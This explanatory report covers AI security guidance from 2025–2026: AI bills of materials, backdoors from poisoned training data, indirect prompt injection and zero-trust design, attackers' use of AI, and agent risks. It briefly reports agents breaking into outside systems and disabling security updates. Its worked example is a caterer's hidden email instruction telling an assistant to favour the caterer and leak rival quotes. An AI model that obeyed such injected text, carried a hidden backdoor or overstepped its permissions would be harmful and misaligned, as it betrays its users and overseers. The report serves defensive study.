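If a developer discovers that a dataset has been poisoned, everyone who uses a model trained on it needs to know. A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a product's components, is meant to make this possible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* calls it a "nested inventory" because a component can have components of its own.

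CISA argued in 2023 that these lists should include AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The cyber agencies of the G7 countries took up the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Led by BSI and its Italian counterpart, ACN, they then spent several months deciding what the lists should include. The result came out on 12 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

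The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) recommends 50 pieces of information in seven groups:

| Group | Items | What the summariser's list might contain |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Its author, date and digital signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Its components, its intended use, and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | The producer, a hash of the weights, the model it was fine-tuned from, known weaknesses |
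| Datasets | 10 | Who collected the data and how, and whether it contains medical records |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Protections in place, certificates, where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime, speed |

With such a list, a hospital could search all its AI systems for a poisoned dataset instead of calling every supplier. The AI list supplements the ordinary software list, which CISA and its partners updated in July with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

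The AI list isn't mandatory, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that the list does little for security unless organisations connect it to tools that look for vulnerabilities. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the agencies will probably revise the list as the technology changes.

The accuracy of a list of an AI system's components depends on whoever writes it. A signature shows that the list is authentic, but the author may have been careless or dishonest. If the author has no access to the model file, the entry for the file's hash should read "unknown". A firm that has fine-tuned somebody else's model may also know very little about the original training data.

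Even a complete and honest list can't include a behaviour that nobody has noticed. The entry for weaknesses covers known ones, so a developer that has unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents has nothing to report. The hash would also be correct, since it would identify the backdoored model. The examples in the performance group include response time and uptime, but not how often a summary leaves out an allergy. The hospital might find that figure in the developer's other documents, if the developer has measured it.

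### Does a model's origin say anything about its behaviour?

A critic could object that provenance records only show who made the model and whether anyone has changed it since, when the hospital wants to know what the summariser will do with a patient's record.

The agencies concede much of this objection. The Australian centre warns that hashes and signatures cannot detect changes made before publication. The NSA and its partners likewise note that content credentials, which are signed labels recording a file's history, don't establish whether the content is true. The 2025 experiments strengthen the objection. A developer could follow every signing rule and still unknowingly sign a model trained on a few hundred poisoned web pages.

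Still, testing a model's behaviour is of little use without provenance. Suppose the firm tries the summariser on 5,000 typical records and finds no serious errors. It can then be about 95% confident that the true error rate on such records is below 0.06%. But this result applies only to the file it tested, so the hospital needs a matching hash to know that it is running the same model and not a later version or a tampered copy. The Australian centre's registry of approved versions requires each version to pass both verification and testing.

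A model's origin can also be indirect evidence of how it behaves. A developer that documents its data and publishes its safety tests has probably been more careful than an anonymous account on a sharing platform. The agencies advise using reputable sources for this reason, and the Australian centre rightly adds that doing so doesn't remove all the risk.

Neither provenance nor ordinary testing deals well with a hidden trigger. The 0.06% figure holds for records like the ones the firm tested, and if none of them contained the trigger, the test didn't measure what happens when one does. Testers can't try every possible phrase. Researchers are working on ways to find backdoors in finished models, but the Australian centre cautions that it is often hard to verify how well the security tools now on sale work.

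An undetected backdoor can do less damage in a summariser that only writes text than in an agent that can change prescriptions. The G7 group therefore considered adding a system's level of autonomy to the list, to help organisations judge how bad a compromise could be. It decided against a separate entry, partly because some countries may deal with autonomy through safety requirements instead.

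## Attacks through inputs: prompt injection and zero trust

Hashes, signatures and bills of materials help a hospital decide whether to trust a model before using it. Once the model is running, it processes text that nobody has vetted, such as web pages and emails from strangers. Prompt injection is an attack through that text. The attacker only needs to write something the model will read, and doesn't have to touch the model, its training data or the hospital's network.

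### A caterer's email

Suppose a hospital's office manager asks three caterers for quotes for a staff lunch. She uses an email assistant, built on a language model, that can search her mailbox, write summaries and send messages. One caterer has added an instruction to its email, in white letters on a white background, for any AI system to recommend this caterer and send it the other two quotes. The manager can't see the instruction, but the assistant's software passes it to the model with the rest of the email.

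When the manager asks for a comparison, the software joins several texts into one prompt: the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the three emails. It splits the prompt into tokens, and the model estimates

P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The formula treats the manager's words and the caterer's words as one sequence. The developer can put labels around the emails, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than a line in an email, so the attack may well fail, but "more likely" is not a guarantee.

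The assistant also can't ignore every request in an email. An honest caterer might write, "Please tell us by Friday how many vegetarians are coming," and a useful assistant would tell the manager and perhaps draft a reply. Both caterers are asking for something, but the manager would be happy to answer only one of them, and the assistant can't always tell which from the text.

### The confused deputy

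This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the caterer has no access to the assistant and reaches it through a document. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives the similar example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV. He suggests treating the problem as a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf.

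The idea is older than language models. Suppose a program that prints reports has permission to change a company's billing records, but its users don't. If a user tells the program to save a report under the name of the billing file, the program overwrites the records. Engineers can prevent this by making the program check the user's permissions instead of its own.

The hospital's assistant is the deputy because it can open the quotes from the caterer's rivals and send email, while the caterer has no right to see those quotes. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", so he doesn't expect engineers to be able to fix them the way they can fix the report program. Engineers can still decide how much authority the assistant has when it reads a stranger's email.

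### Why the comparison with SQL injection fails

Many security specialists first understood prompt injection by comparing it with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a hospital website lets staff search by surname, a carelessly written program may paste whatever they type into an SQL command. An attacker can then type a piece of SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it.

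A parameterised query fixes this completely. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a value to look up, never as part of the command.

The NCSC once made the comparison itself. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had said two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". On 8 December 2025, David C called the comparison dangerous, because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. His argument goes roughly like this:

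1. SQL injection has a complete fix because databases process commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation.
2. A language model has no such separation inside it, only a next token to predict.
3. Defences that teach or show a model which text is data make attacks harder without ruling them out.
4. Some attacks will therefore succeed as long as a model reads text from untrusted sources.
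5. Designers should therefore limit the damage a successful attack can do. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

The first premise is sound, but even a complete fix has to reach the people who write software. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and safer defaults became normal only after years of data leaks. Although David C thinks SQL injection is a poor guide to fixing prompt injection, he fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

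The second premise is true of current models. *Analyzing Secure AI Design Principles*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, likewise describes an instruction to a model as "much more a suggestion". Future models may differ. Some ARM processors already tag memory by purpose, and someone might find a way to tag tokens by source. Such a model would still need a way to handle the honest caterer's question about vegetarians. David C allows for this uncertainty, saying only that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a fix as good as the one for SQL injection.

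Most of the research concerns the third premise. Developers have tried to detect attacks, train models to prioritize the real instructions, and mark outside text as data. These methods help. Microsoft found that marking outside text made injection harder, and even simple tags around it can help. Filters that look for known phrases are much weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

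As with attempts to steal weights, small chances of success add up for an attacker who keeps trying. If a defence failed against one attempt in 100, an attacker making 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who learns from failures may need fewer attempts, and a provider that notices the failures may block the sender before one succeeds.

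Experts outside the NCSC are at least as pessimistic. Linux Pro Magazine's *Security for LLM Agents* quotes the security specialist Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." His judgement concerns current systems and does not prove that defence is impossible. The term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, and SQL injection was still years from its peak at the same age.

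Research on system design supports David C's conclusion. He cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH as one of the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design. Some of the same researchers then described different architectures for different situations. David C recommends safeguards outside the language model that restrict what the system can do. The model may always be confusable, but a hospital can still rule out particular consequences. For example, if the assistant's account has no permission to send email, no wording in a caterer's message can make it send any.

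### Zero trust, principle by principle

BSI and ANSSI had reached much the same view in August 2025, when they published a joint paper on applying zero trust to systems based on language models. NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published* traces zero trust to the idea of "assume breach", which means designing a network as though an attacker were already inside. Every user, device and program gets only minimal rights. An older office network might let a computer open a shared folder simply because it was in the building, while a zero trust network checks identity and permission on every request.

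Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) summarises the reasoning: indirect prompt injection threatens confidentiality, integrity and availability, so nobody should blindly trust the answers or automatic actions of a system that an attacker may have compromised. The article mistakenly credits the French part of the work to the data protection authority CNIL.

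*Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* has six principles, according to its entry in the catalogue of Uniandes, a Colombian university. They concern the application built around a model and are meant to reduce the risk of attacks through inputs, data poisoning and attacks on privacy. BSI and ANSSI don't prescribe particular technologies, and following the principles is voluntary. The caterer's email can show what each principle might mean in practice.

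The first principle is **authentication and authorisation**, which means establishing who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. It addresses the confused deputy most directly. The hospital could give the assistant its own account with fewer rights than the manager's, and check those rights each time the assistant tries to open or send a message. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also recommends least privilege and "complete mediation", the rule that a system must check every access. It notes that such principles have guided the design of secure systems for five decades. The paper's own framework for agents, AgentSandbox, is conceptual, so it illustrates the approach but does not show how well it works.

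**Input and output restrictions** are meant to filter out hostile text and prevent leaks. The software could remove text that a human reader can't see, which would stop the white line but not the same words in black. Output needs restricting too, because information can leave without a message being sent. If a summary contains a picture that loads automatically from someone else's server, the picture's address can carry private data to that server. Showing summaries as plain text, without active links, prevents this.

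**Sandboxing** means running a program in an isolated environment, so that an attacker who takes control of one part of a system can't easily reach the others. The part of the assistant that reads outside email would have no connection to patient records. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection Resilient LLMs* recommends a similar measure, microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones with controls between them.

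**Monitoring, reporting and controlling** address the risk that an attack goes unnoticed. David C suggests logging what the model receives, what it produces and which tools it tries to use. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so a series of refused requests to send email may reveal the attack before it succeeds. The hospital would have to protect the logs too, because they would contain the manager's correspondence.

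**Threat intelligence** is information about who is attacking and how, and it helps keep defences up to date. If other hospitals have seen instructions hidden in calendar invitations, this hospital can test its assistant with a similar invitation before an attacker sends one. It is less useful for blocking exact phrases, since the next attacker will choose different ones.

**Awareness** is about the people who build and use the system. David C has noticed that many colleagues experienced in web security misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it works like SQL injection. A developer who assumes this may buy a filter and consider the problem solved. The office manager also needs to know that a caterer can influence what the assistant tells her about the caterer's quote.

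ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), a short summary of the joint paper, picks out three measures: limiting access rights, making the system's decisions transparent and keeping critical decisions under human supervision. BSI and ANSSI acknowledge that "residual risks may remain" even if an organisation follows every principle.

### BSI's guide to evasion attacks

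In November 2025, BSI followed the joint paper with a more practical guide of its own, on countering evasion attacks against large language models. These attacks, which include prompt injection and jailbreaks, use inputs to get around a model's safeguards while it is running, rather than tampering with its training. According to BSI's announcement, quoted in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (Paganini, 2025), the guide is for developers and IT managers at companies and public authorities that run a ready-made model such as OpenAI's GPT.

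BSI concentrates on countermeasures because the attacks vary so much. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) lists what an attacker can vary, including the aim, the way into the system, the component under attack and whether to disguise the text. A defence against one combination may not work against another. BSI compiled its findings from public sources, so the guide organises known defences and does not test new ones.

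The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* divides the countermeasures into three broad groups, which are technical filters, secure ways of writing prompts, and organisational protections, including staff training and tests in which people deliberately attack the system. Paganini also mentions sandboxing, retrieving documents only from trusted sources, and asking the user to confirm an action before the system carries it out. BSI expects organisations to combine several layers of protection, since there is "no single bullet proof solution".

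An organisation that doesn't know where to begin can start with BSI's baseline. ayedo's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a company blog post, names three of its measures:

- **Model Action Privilege Minimization** applies least privilege to the actions a model can take.
- **Labels and Reasoning of Data and Action** adds labels and reasons to the data a system uses and to what it does.
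- **Structured Prompts** keep the parts of a prompt, such as instructions and outside text, in separate and clearly marked places.

The expected damage from an attack is roughly the probability that it succeeds multiplied by the harm it does if it succeeds. Structured prompts reduce the probability, and minimal privileges reduce the harm. An attacker who keeps trying can push the overall probability of success towards 1, so limiting the harm is the more dependable protection.

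This reasoning works less well for jailbreaks, which BSI puts in the same category. Taking away the assistant's permissions helps against the caterer, who wants it to do something. But someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get dangerous instructions wants the text itself, which a chatbot can produce without tools or access to private data. The provider therefore has to rely more on training and filters.

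### The model as an untrusted component

All this advice treats the model as something the rest of the system must guard against. The 2023 guidelines treated a downloaded model file as untrusted code, and BSI and ANSSI extend that distrust to the running model's output. Even if a hospital buys a model from a careful developer, verifies its signature and tests it thoroughly, the hospital still has to distrust the model's output, because a stranger's email may have influenced that output.

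The most reliable defences against prompt injection are in the architecture around the model. ANSSI had limited its 2024 recommendations to that architecture.

If the hospital doesn't trust the model, it has to rely on the program that checks permissions, the software that cleans up the output and the person who approves critical actions. Engineers can inspect a rule that blocks outgoing email and confirm that it applies to every message, which they can't do for a model's behaviour. They lose this advantage if another language model guards the assistant, since an attacker may be able to confuse that one too.

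The person who approves actions is also a weak point. If the manager has to confirm 60 actions a day, she will probably stop reading them carefully. One of the principles Zhang and colleagues list is "psychological acceptability", an old term meaning that security measures should be easy enough for people to use properly. If she had to approve only messages that go to a new address or contain someone else's document, she would have fewer decisions to make and more reason to look at each one.

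As with the agent that turned off security updates, limits on permissions also help when nobody has attacked the model.

### What the assistant can still do

A simple rule for permissions came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C calls "attractively simple". When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. NCC Group similarly argues that the functions available to a model should change with the data it receives. For the assistant, this means

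permissions after reading = manager's permissions ∩ caterer's permissions

where ∩ means only what both are allowed to do. A caterer can't open the manager's mailbox, so after reading a caterer's email, the assistant can't either.

Applied strictly, this rule stops the leak, but it also stops the assistant from comparing the quotes, as the manager wanted. Once the assistant has read the first quote, it may no longer read the second, because the first caterer has no right to see that quote. The hospital could relax the rule and let the assistant read all three emails as long as it can write only to the manager. The table shows this compromise and some alternatives.

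| What the assistant may do | What the hidden line could still achieve | What the manager gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read all mail and send messages by itself | Leak the rival quotes or other mail, bias the comparison | Nothing |
| Read all mail, but send only with her approval | Bias the comparison, or leak mail if she approves carelessly | Time |
| Read the three quotes and write only to her | Bias the comparison | Automatic replies |
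| Read each quote in isolation | Bias the summary of that caterer's own quote | A ready-made comparison |
| Extract only the price from each quote, for an ordinary program to compare | Produce a wrong price for that caterer | Any description of the food |

The third design protects confidentiality well, provided the summary can't load anything from outside. It does little for integrity, since the caterer can still push its own offer to the top. It doesn't secure availability either, because a hidden line might stop the assistant from producing a comparison, though the manager would notice and open the emails herself.

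She is much less likely to notice a biased recommendation. The assistant has opened only emails it was allowed to and written only to the person it works for, so nothing in a permissions log would look unusual. She could find the bias by reading the three quotes herself, but she was using the assistant to avoid that work.

With a staff lunch, the hospital can accept that risk because the worst likely outcome is overpaying for food. If the same assistant summarised referral letters from other clinics, a line hidden in one of them could change what a doctor reads about a patient, even if the assistant stayed within its permissions. The doctor would have to check the summary against the letter before acting on it, and the hospital would have to count that time when deciding whether the assistant was worth having.

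## AI in the hands of attackers: threat assessments and warnings

An attacker can use AI to steal patient records from a hospital that has never bought an AI system. The attacker might ask a language model to write a convincing email that appears to come from the IT department, or to look for flaws in the hospital's old software. Advice on protecting model weights and training data or preventing prompt injection doesn't help here, because the attacker is the one using the AI.

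Attackers' use of AI is the AI threat closest to a cyber agency's existing work. It involves human adversaries with motives, and the victims are organisations the agency already advises. An agency that tracks hacker groups can observe them adopting AI without having to understand why a language model answers as it does. The NCSC can also draw on classified intelligence, as well as industry knowledge, academic work and public sources.

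The agencies mostly treat attackers' use of AI as ordinary hacking with better tools. It is not clearly part of AI security, because a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write emails hasn't attacked an AI system. Under Khlaaf's criterion, the direction of harm, this would be a safety matter.

### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the NCSC published on 24 January 2024, looks two years ahead and does not cover threats to AI systems. Its forecasts use a "probability yardstick" that British intelligence analysts share. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35% and a "remote chance" 5% or less.

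The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving existing methods. Novices would gain most in phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords or deliver malware, though they started from a low base. AI would give even the most capable states little help in moving through a network after a break-in. Finding flaws and writing malware would still depend on human experts, and more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. These judgements assumed no major breakthrough in AI. The NCSC warned that a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists.

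In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, the NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit software flaws. It said attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time. The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so it thought a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace and those that didn't. It also warned that attackers may get into a company's network through its AI systems, for example by manipulating a chatbot.

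Later events have cast the most doubt on the forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" because skilled people would need to stay involved. Anthropic later reported that a group called GTG-1002 had used AI agents in an espionage operation. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, the agents mapped targets, exploited flaws, moved through networks and analysed what they found. The case doesn't clearly refute the forecast, because people were still behind the operation and Palo Alto Networks sells defences against such attacks.

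In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended simulated network. It then built harder simulations with the NCSC's advice. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

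The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the simulation wasn't a perfect copy of a live company network. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. The results are evidence of the models' abilities and don't measure what attackers would do, which was the subject of the 2025 forecast. But the NCSC made that forecast because the work needed skilled people, and that reason is now much weaker.

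### The outlook to 2028

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review, *State of the Cyber Nation*, together with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the threat up to 2028. The best-known forecast is about ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*.

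Summaries often lose the exact wording. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, changes "highly likely" to "likely", which lowers the probability on the yardstick from 80–90% to 55–75%. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* makes the same change to a forecast that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave in a June lecture hosted by the think tank. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as saying "highly likely".

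| Published | Forecast | Term used | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2024 | More attacks, with greater impact, within two years | Almost certain | Hard to check, because the incident counts don't separate out attacks that used AI |
| May 2025 | A divide between systems that keep pace with AI and those that don't | Almost certain | The NCSC says the gap is widening |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Two models have broken into a hardened network in a simulation, with safeguards off |
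| June 2026 | Attackers use AI against known flaws in old infrastructure technology by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| Nov 2026 | AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| Nov 2026 | Russia and China use AI more routinely in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Open, though Russian hackers already adapt open models |

The ransomware forecast may be hard to check even in 2028. Investigators who find ransomware often can't tell whether its author used a language model to write it. If that use is enough to make malware "AI-powered", the forecast could come true without anyone knowing. The forecast would be easier to check, and less likely to come true, if the term covered only malware that uses a model while running.

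In late November, a cyberattack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government hasn't named the tools or methods, and that its assessment isn't a completed forensic finding.

### What the incident figures count

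The annual review covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. In that time the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks and gave support in 337 cases, 80 of them "nationally significant", according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, explains that this term covers the top three categories on the NCSC's severity scale, and reports 204 nationally significant incidents out of 429 in the previous review.

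The number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, but the same review warned of "an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The two are compatible, because the NCSC dates a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, just after the review period ended. But the annual figures don't support the warning. They count cases that came to the NCSC's attention, whether or not the attacker used AI. They could fall because there were fewer serious attacks, because defences improved, or because the NCSC changed which cases it took on.

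In June, Horne said the NCSC had dealt with about 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, but news reports differ on the period this covers. Computer Weekly reports that the incidents happened between January and May 2026, which would be 40 a month. Fakti.bg's *Прогнозират AI атаки срещу критичната инфраструктура на Острова до 2028 г*, a Bulgarian news report, puts the number at just over 200 in the year to May, or about 17 a month. The longer period fits better with the 337 supported cases in the whole review year, if both figures count the same kind of case.

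The review also found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote access service. This is good evidence that attackers still get in by familiar routes. Basic measures would not necessarily have stopped all of these attacks, though, because someone who breaks into a public website may use a ten-year-old flaw or one that nobody else has found.

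### The Five Eyes leaders' statement

The heads of six agencies, two of them American, signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) on 22 June. They told boards and executives to treat cyber risk as a core business risk instead of leaving it to the IT department.

Their central claim is that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months," but didn't say how many months or what would have to happen for the claim to be true. They also didn't use the probability terms of the NCSC's assessments or cite any evidence. Later in the statement, they use "months" for a more modest claim, that an organisation's assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in that time.

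The Zero Energy result, which came a little over five months later, supports the claim about what models can do, but it can't show that hospitals and power stations now face such attacks. The statement works better as a reason to spend sooner than as a forecast.

The leaders recommend five actions, which they describe as "not new, but are now urgent":

1. **Reduce the attack surface.** Ask whether each system needs to be connected at all, and isolate those that don't.
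2. **Patch faster.** Attackers exploit new flaws sooner, and the systems that run physical equipment often wait a long time for updates.
3. **Deal with legacy systems.** Old products that no longer get security fixes are easy targets.
4. **Tighten access.** Limit who can reach critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
5. **Prepare for incidents.** Assume that someone will get in, rehearse the response, and concentrate on fast containment and recovery.

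### Using AI for defence

The leaders also want defenders to use AI, because their adversaries already do. They expect AI to help organisations find flaws earlier, write better software, spot unusual behaviour and respond faster.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* describes how AI can find forgotten devices on a network, check new code before release, sort through alerts and draft incident reports. AI can also detect when several minor weaknesses combine into a serious one. If a hospital has a badly configured server, an account with too many permissions and a small software bug, three teams might each put off fixing their own problem. A model with data on all three can identify that together they give an attacker a route to patient records.

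A model with all this information about the hospital would itself be a valuable target. It also processes logs and emails that attackers can influence, so prompt injection is another risk. The directorate therefore wants least privilege for the AI tools and human approval for high-impact decisions. It warns that people may rely on the tools too much or tire of checking them. It adds that finding vulnerabilities doesn't by itself make an organisation more secure. In a British pilot called Project DROMOS, frontier AI found hundreds of potential issues in government code, which someone still has to check and repair.

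Attackers have less to worry about than defenders when their AI makes mistakes. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose AI crashes a server can move on to another victim. Before a hospital lets AI disconnect a server, it has to find out which wards depend on that server and agree who takes the blame if the AI is wrong.

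Access to the best models also depends on politics. Shortly before the Five Eyes leaders urged companies to defend themselves with AI, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable models to foreign users, and Anthropic froze almost all access worldwide, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Many of those companies therefore couldn't get two of the most capable models. New Zealand's cyber security centre said in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* that it had access to frontier models, which it didn't name, but this doesn't directly help other organisations in the country, such as hospitals.

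### Urgent warning, familiar advice

The five actions would have been sensible advice before ChatGPT. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* refers to "often-repeated recommendations". When Haigh published his own list in December, he acknowledged that nothing on it was new, but he set a stricter deadline, telling organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

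Critics can fairly object that repeating the advice hasn't worked. Sam Thornton of the security company Bridewell told ITPro that he finds it "frustrating" to still be discussing default passwords after more than 20 years in the field. After the 2025 review, Jarnecki (2025) of RUSI questioned whether Britain's strategy was moving fast enough. An organisation that has ignored warnings about old software for a decade may need money or a legal duty more than another warning.

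There is also a technical objection, that patching only helps once a patch exists. Jones (2026), of the security company Darktrace, writes that exploitation often begins before a flaw even has an official identifier. Suppose attackers start to exploit a flaw on day *e*, and a hospital installs the fix on day *p*, both counted from the day the fix comes out. The number of days the hospital is exposed is

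max(0, p − e)

If the hospital takes 14 days to patch and attackers need five to exploit the flaw, it is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 13 days, but a hospital that patches within a day is safe. If the attackers found the flaw ten days before the fix came out, *e* is −10, and even a hospital that patches immediately has been exposed for ten days. Faster patching therefore protects well against AI that speeds up attacks on known flaws, but only partly against AI that discovers new ones.

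The agencies say AI has exposed old weaknesses rather than created them. Horne expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find long-tolerated vulnerabilities on a huge scale, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (ITPro, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*).

The NCSC's November advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), gives some evidence for this from real attacks. It covers "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model operate ordinary security tools and adapt each attempt to the results of the last. Since September, organisations in several sectors have reported attacks with these frameworks, some of which took services offline or gave the attackers a foothold. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC found that the tools were faster, cheaper and more persistent than ordinary attackers but could do nothing those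 attackers couldn't, and that the weaknesses they exploited weren't new.

The reply is also stronger for the five actions together than for patching alone. Most remote attackers cannot reach a scanner with no internet connection, whether or not the flaw in its software is known. Limited permissions make it harder for an intruder to spread, and a rehearsed response shortens the outage.

Zero Energy is an awkward case for the agencies because the models got into a simulated network that, Haigh noted, may be *more* secure than many real ones. An organisation with better defences than most could still lose to such a model unless its staff noticed the attack and stopped it. The test provides no evidence on whether a good security team would do so. SecurityBrief UK quotes an industry view that attackers are running known techniques faster, as the agencies say, but that organisations need to follow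 attackers' activity as well as harden their own systems. Haigh's list includes detection and monitoring, though the leaders give them less attention in their five actions.

Better evidence could settle much of this. The NCSC could publish, for each AI-assisted attack it investigates, whether a fix was available and which of the five actions would have stopped the attacker. The AI Security Institute could repeat its tests with a security team on duty, adding one defence at a time. Researchers could also compare organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for basic protections, with similar uncertified ones. If the certified organisations start to suffer as many serious break-ins as the others, the basics are no longer enough, but if AI-assisted attacks keep hitting mainly uncertified organisations, the agencies are right to keep giving the same advice.

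### What the agencies ask of model developers

The leaders' statement assigns nearly all the work to the organisations that may be attacked. It says that secure by design must become standard practice, and its last line calls on industry leaders, "including vendors", to act and work together. It sets no specific tasks for the companies that build frontier models, such as testing a model's hacking skills before release, restricting who can use those skills, watching for misuse or warning the agencies about a dangerous new model.

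Secure by design doesn't fill this gap, because a model that resists every attack could still help a criminal break into a hospital. The NCSC's 2025 assessment mentioned "a risk" that developers would put fast releases ahead of security, which the NCSC's press release strengthened to a claim that they "will almost certainly" do so. But that warning, too, was about AI systems that attackers could compromise or misuse because of poor security.

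The omission is odd because the NCSC knows that developers' safeguards matter. In 2025 it considered skilled criminals highly likely to focus on getting around them, and the AI Security Institute had to switch them off for its test. The intended readers partly explain the omission, since a statement for hospital boards isn't an obvious place to instruct developers such as OpenAI. The agencies have also addressed developers elsewhere. In October, CISA and the NSA gave them advice on test environments after developers' own agents had broken into outside systems. Safeguards on a company's servers also don't restrict the open models that Russian hackers have been retraining.

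Burnham was more direct about developers after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. He called for international safeguards, including developer transparency, independent oversight and measures to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors".

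## Model behaviour as a security risk: the 2026 guidance on AI agents

An organisation's own AI agent can do serious damage even if nobody has hacked it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six Five Eyes agencies on 1 May 2026, covers this risk from how agents behave, as well as attacks on agents and weaknesses in them. The document names no lead author, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes in *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* that it "joined" ASD's ACSC, which suggests that the Australians led the work.

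Unlike a chatbot, an agent pursues goals that nobody has fully specified. An administrator might tell it to minimise a server's downtime and leave it to work out how. An agent combines a language model with tools, data sources, a memory and a way of planning, and some can create other agents to do parts of a job. If an agent misunderstands its instructions, it may act on the mistake for hours before anyone checks, whereas a chatbot would only give the user a bad answer.

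### Five classes of risk

ASD's ACSC and its co-authors sort the risks into five classes and give a scenario for each.

| Class | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent to approve payments |
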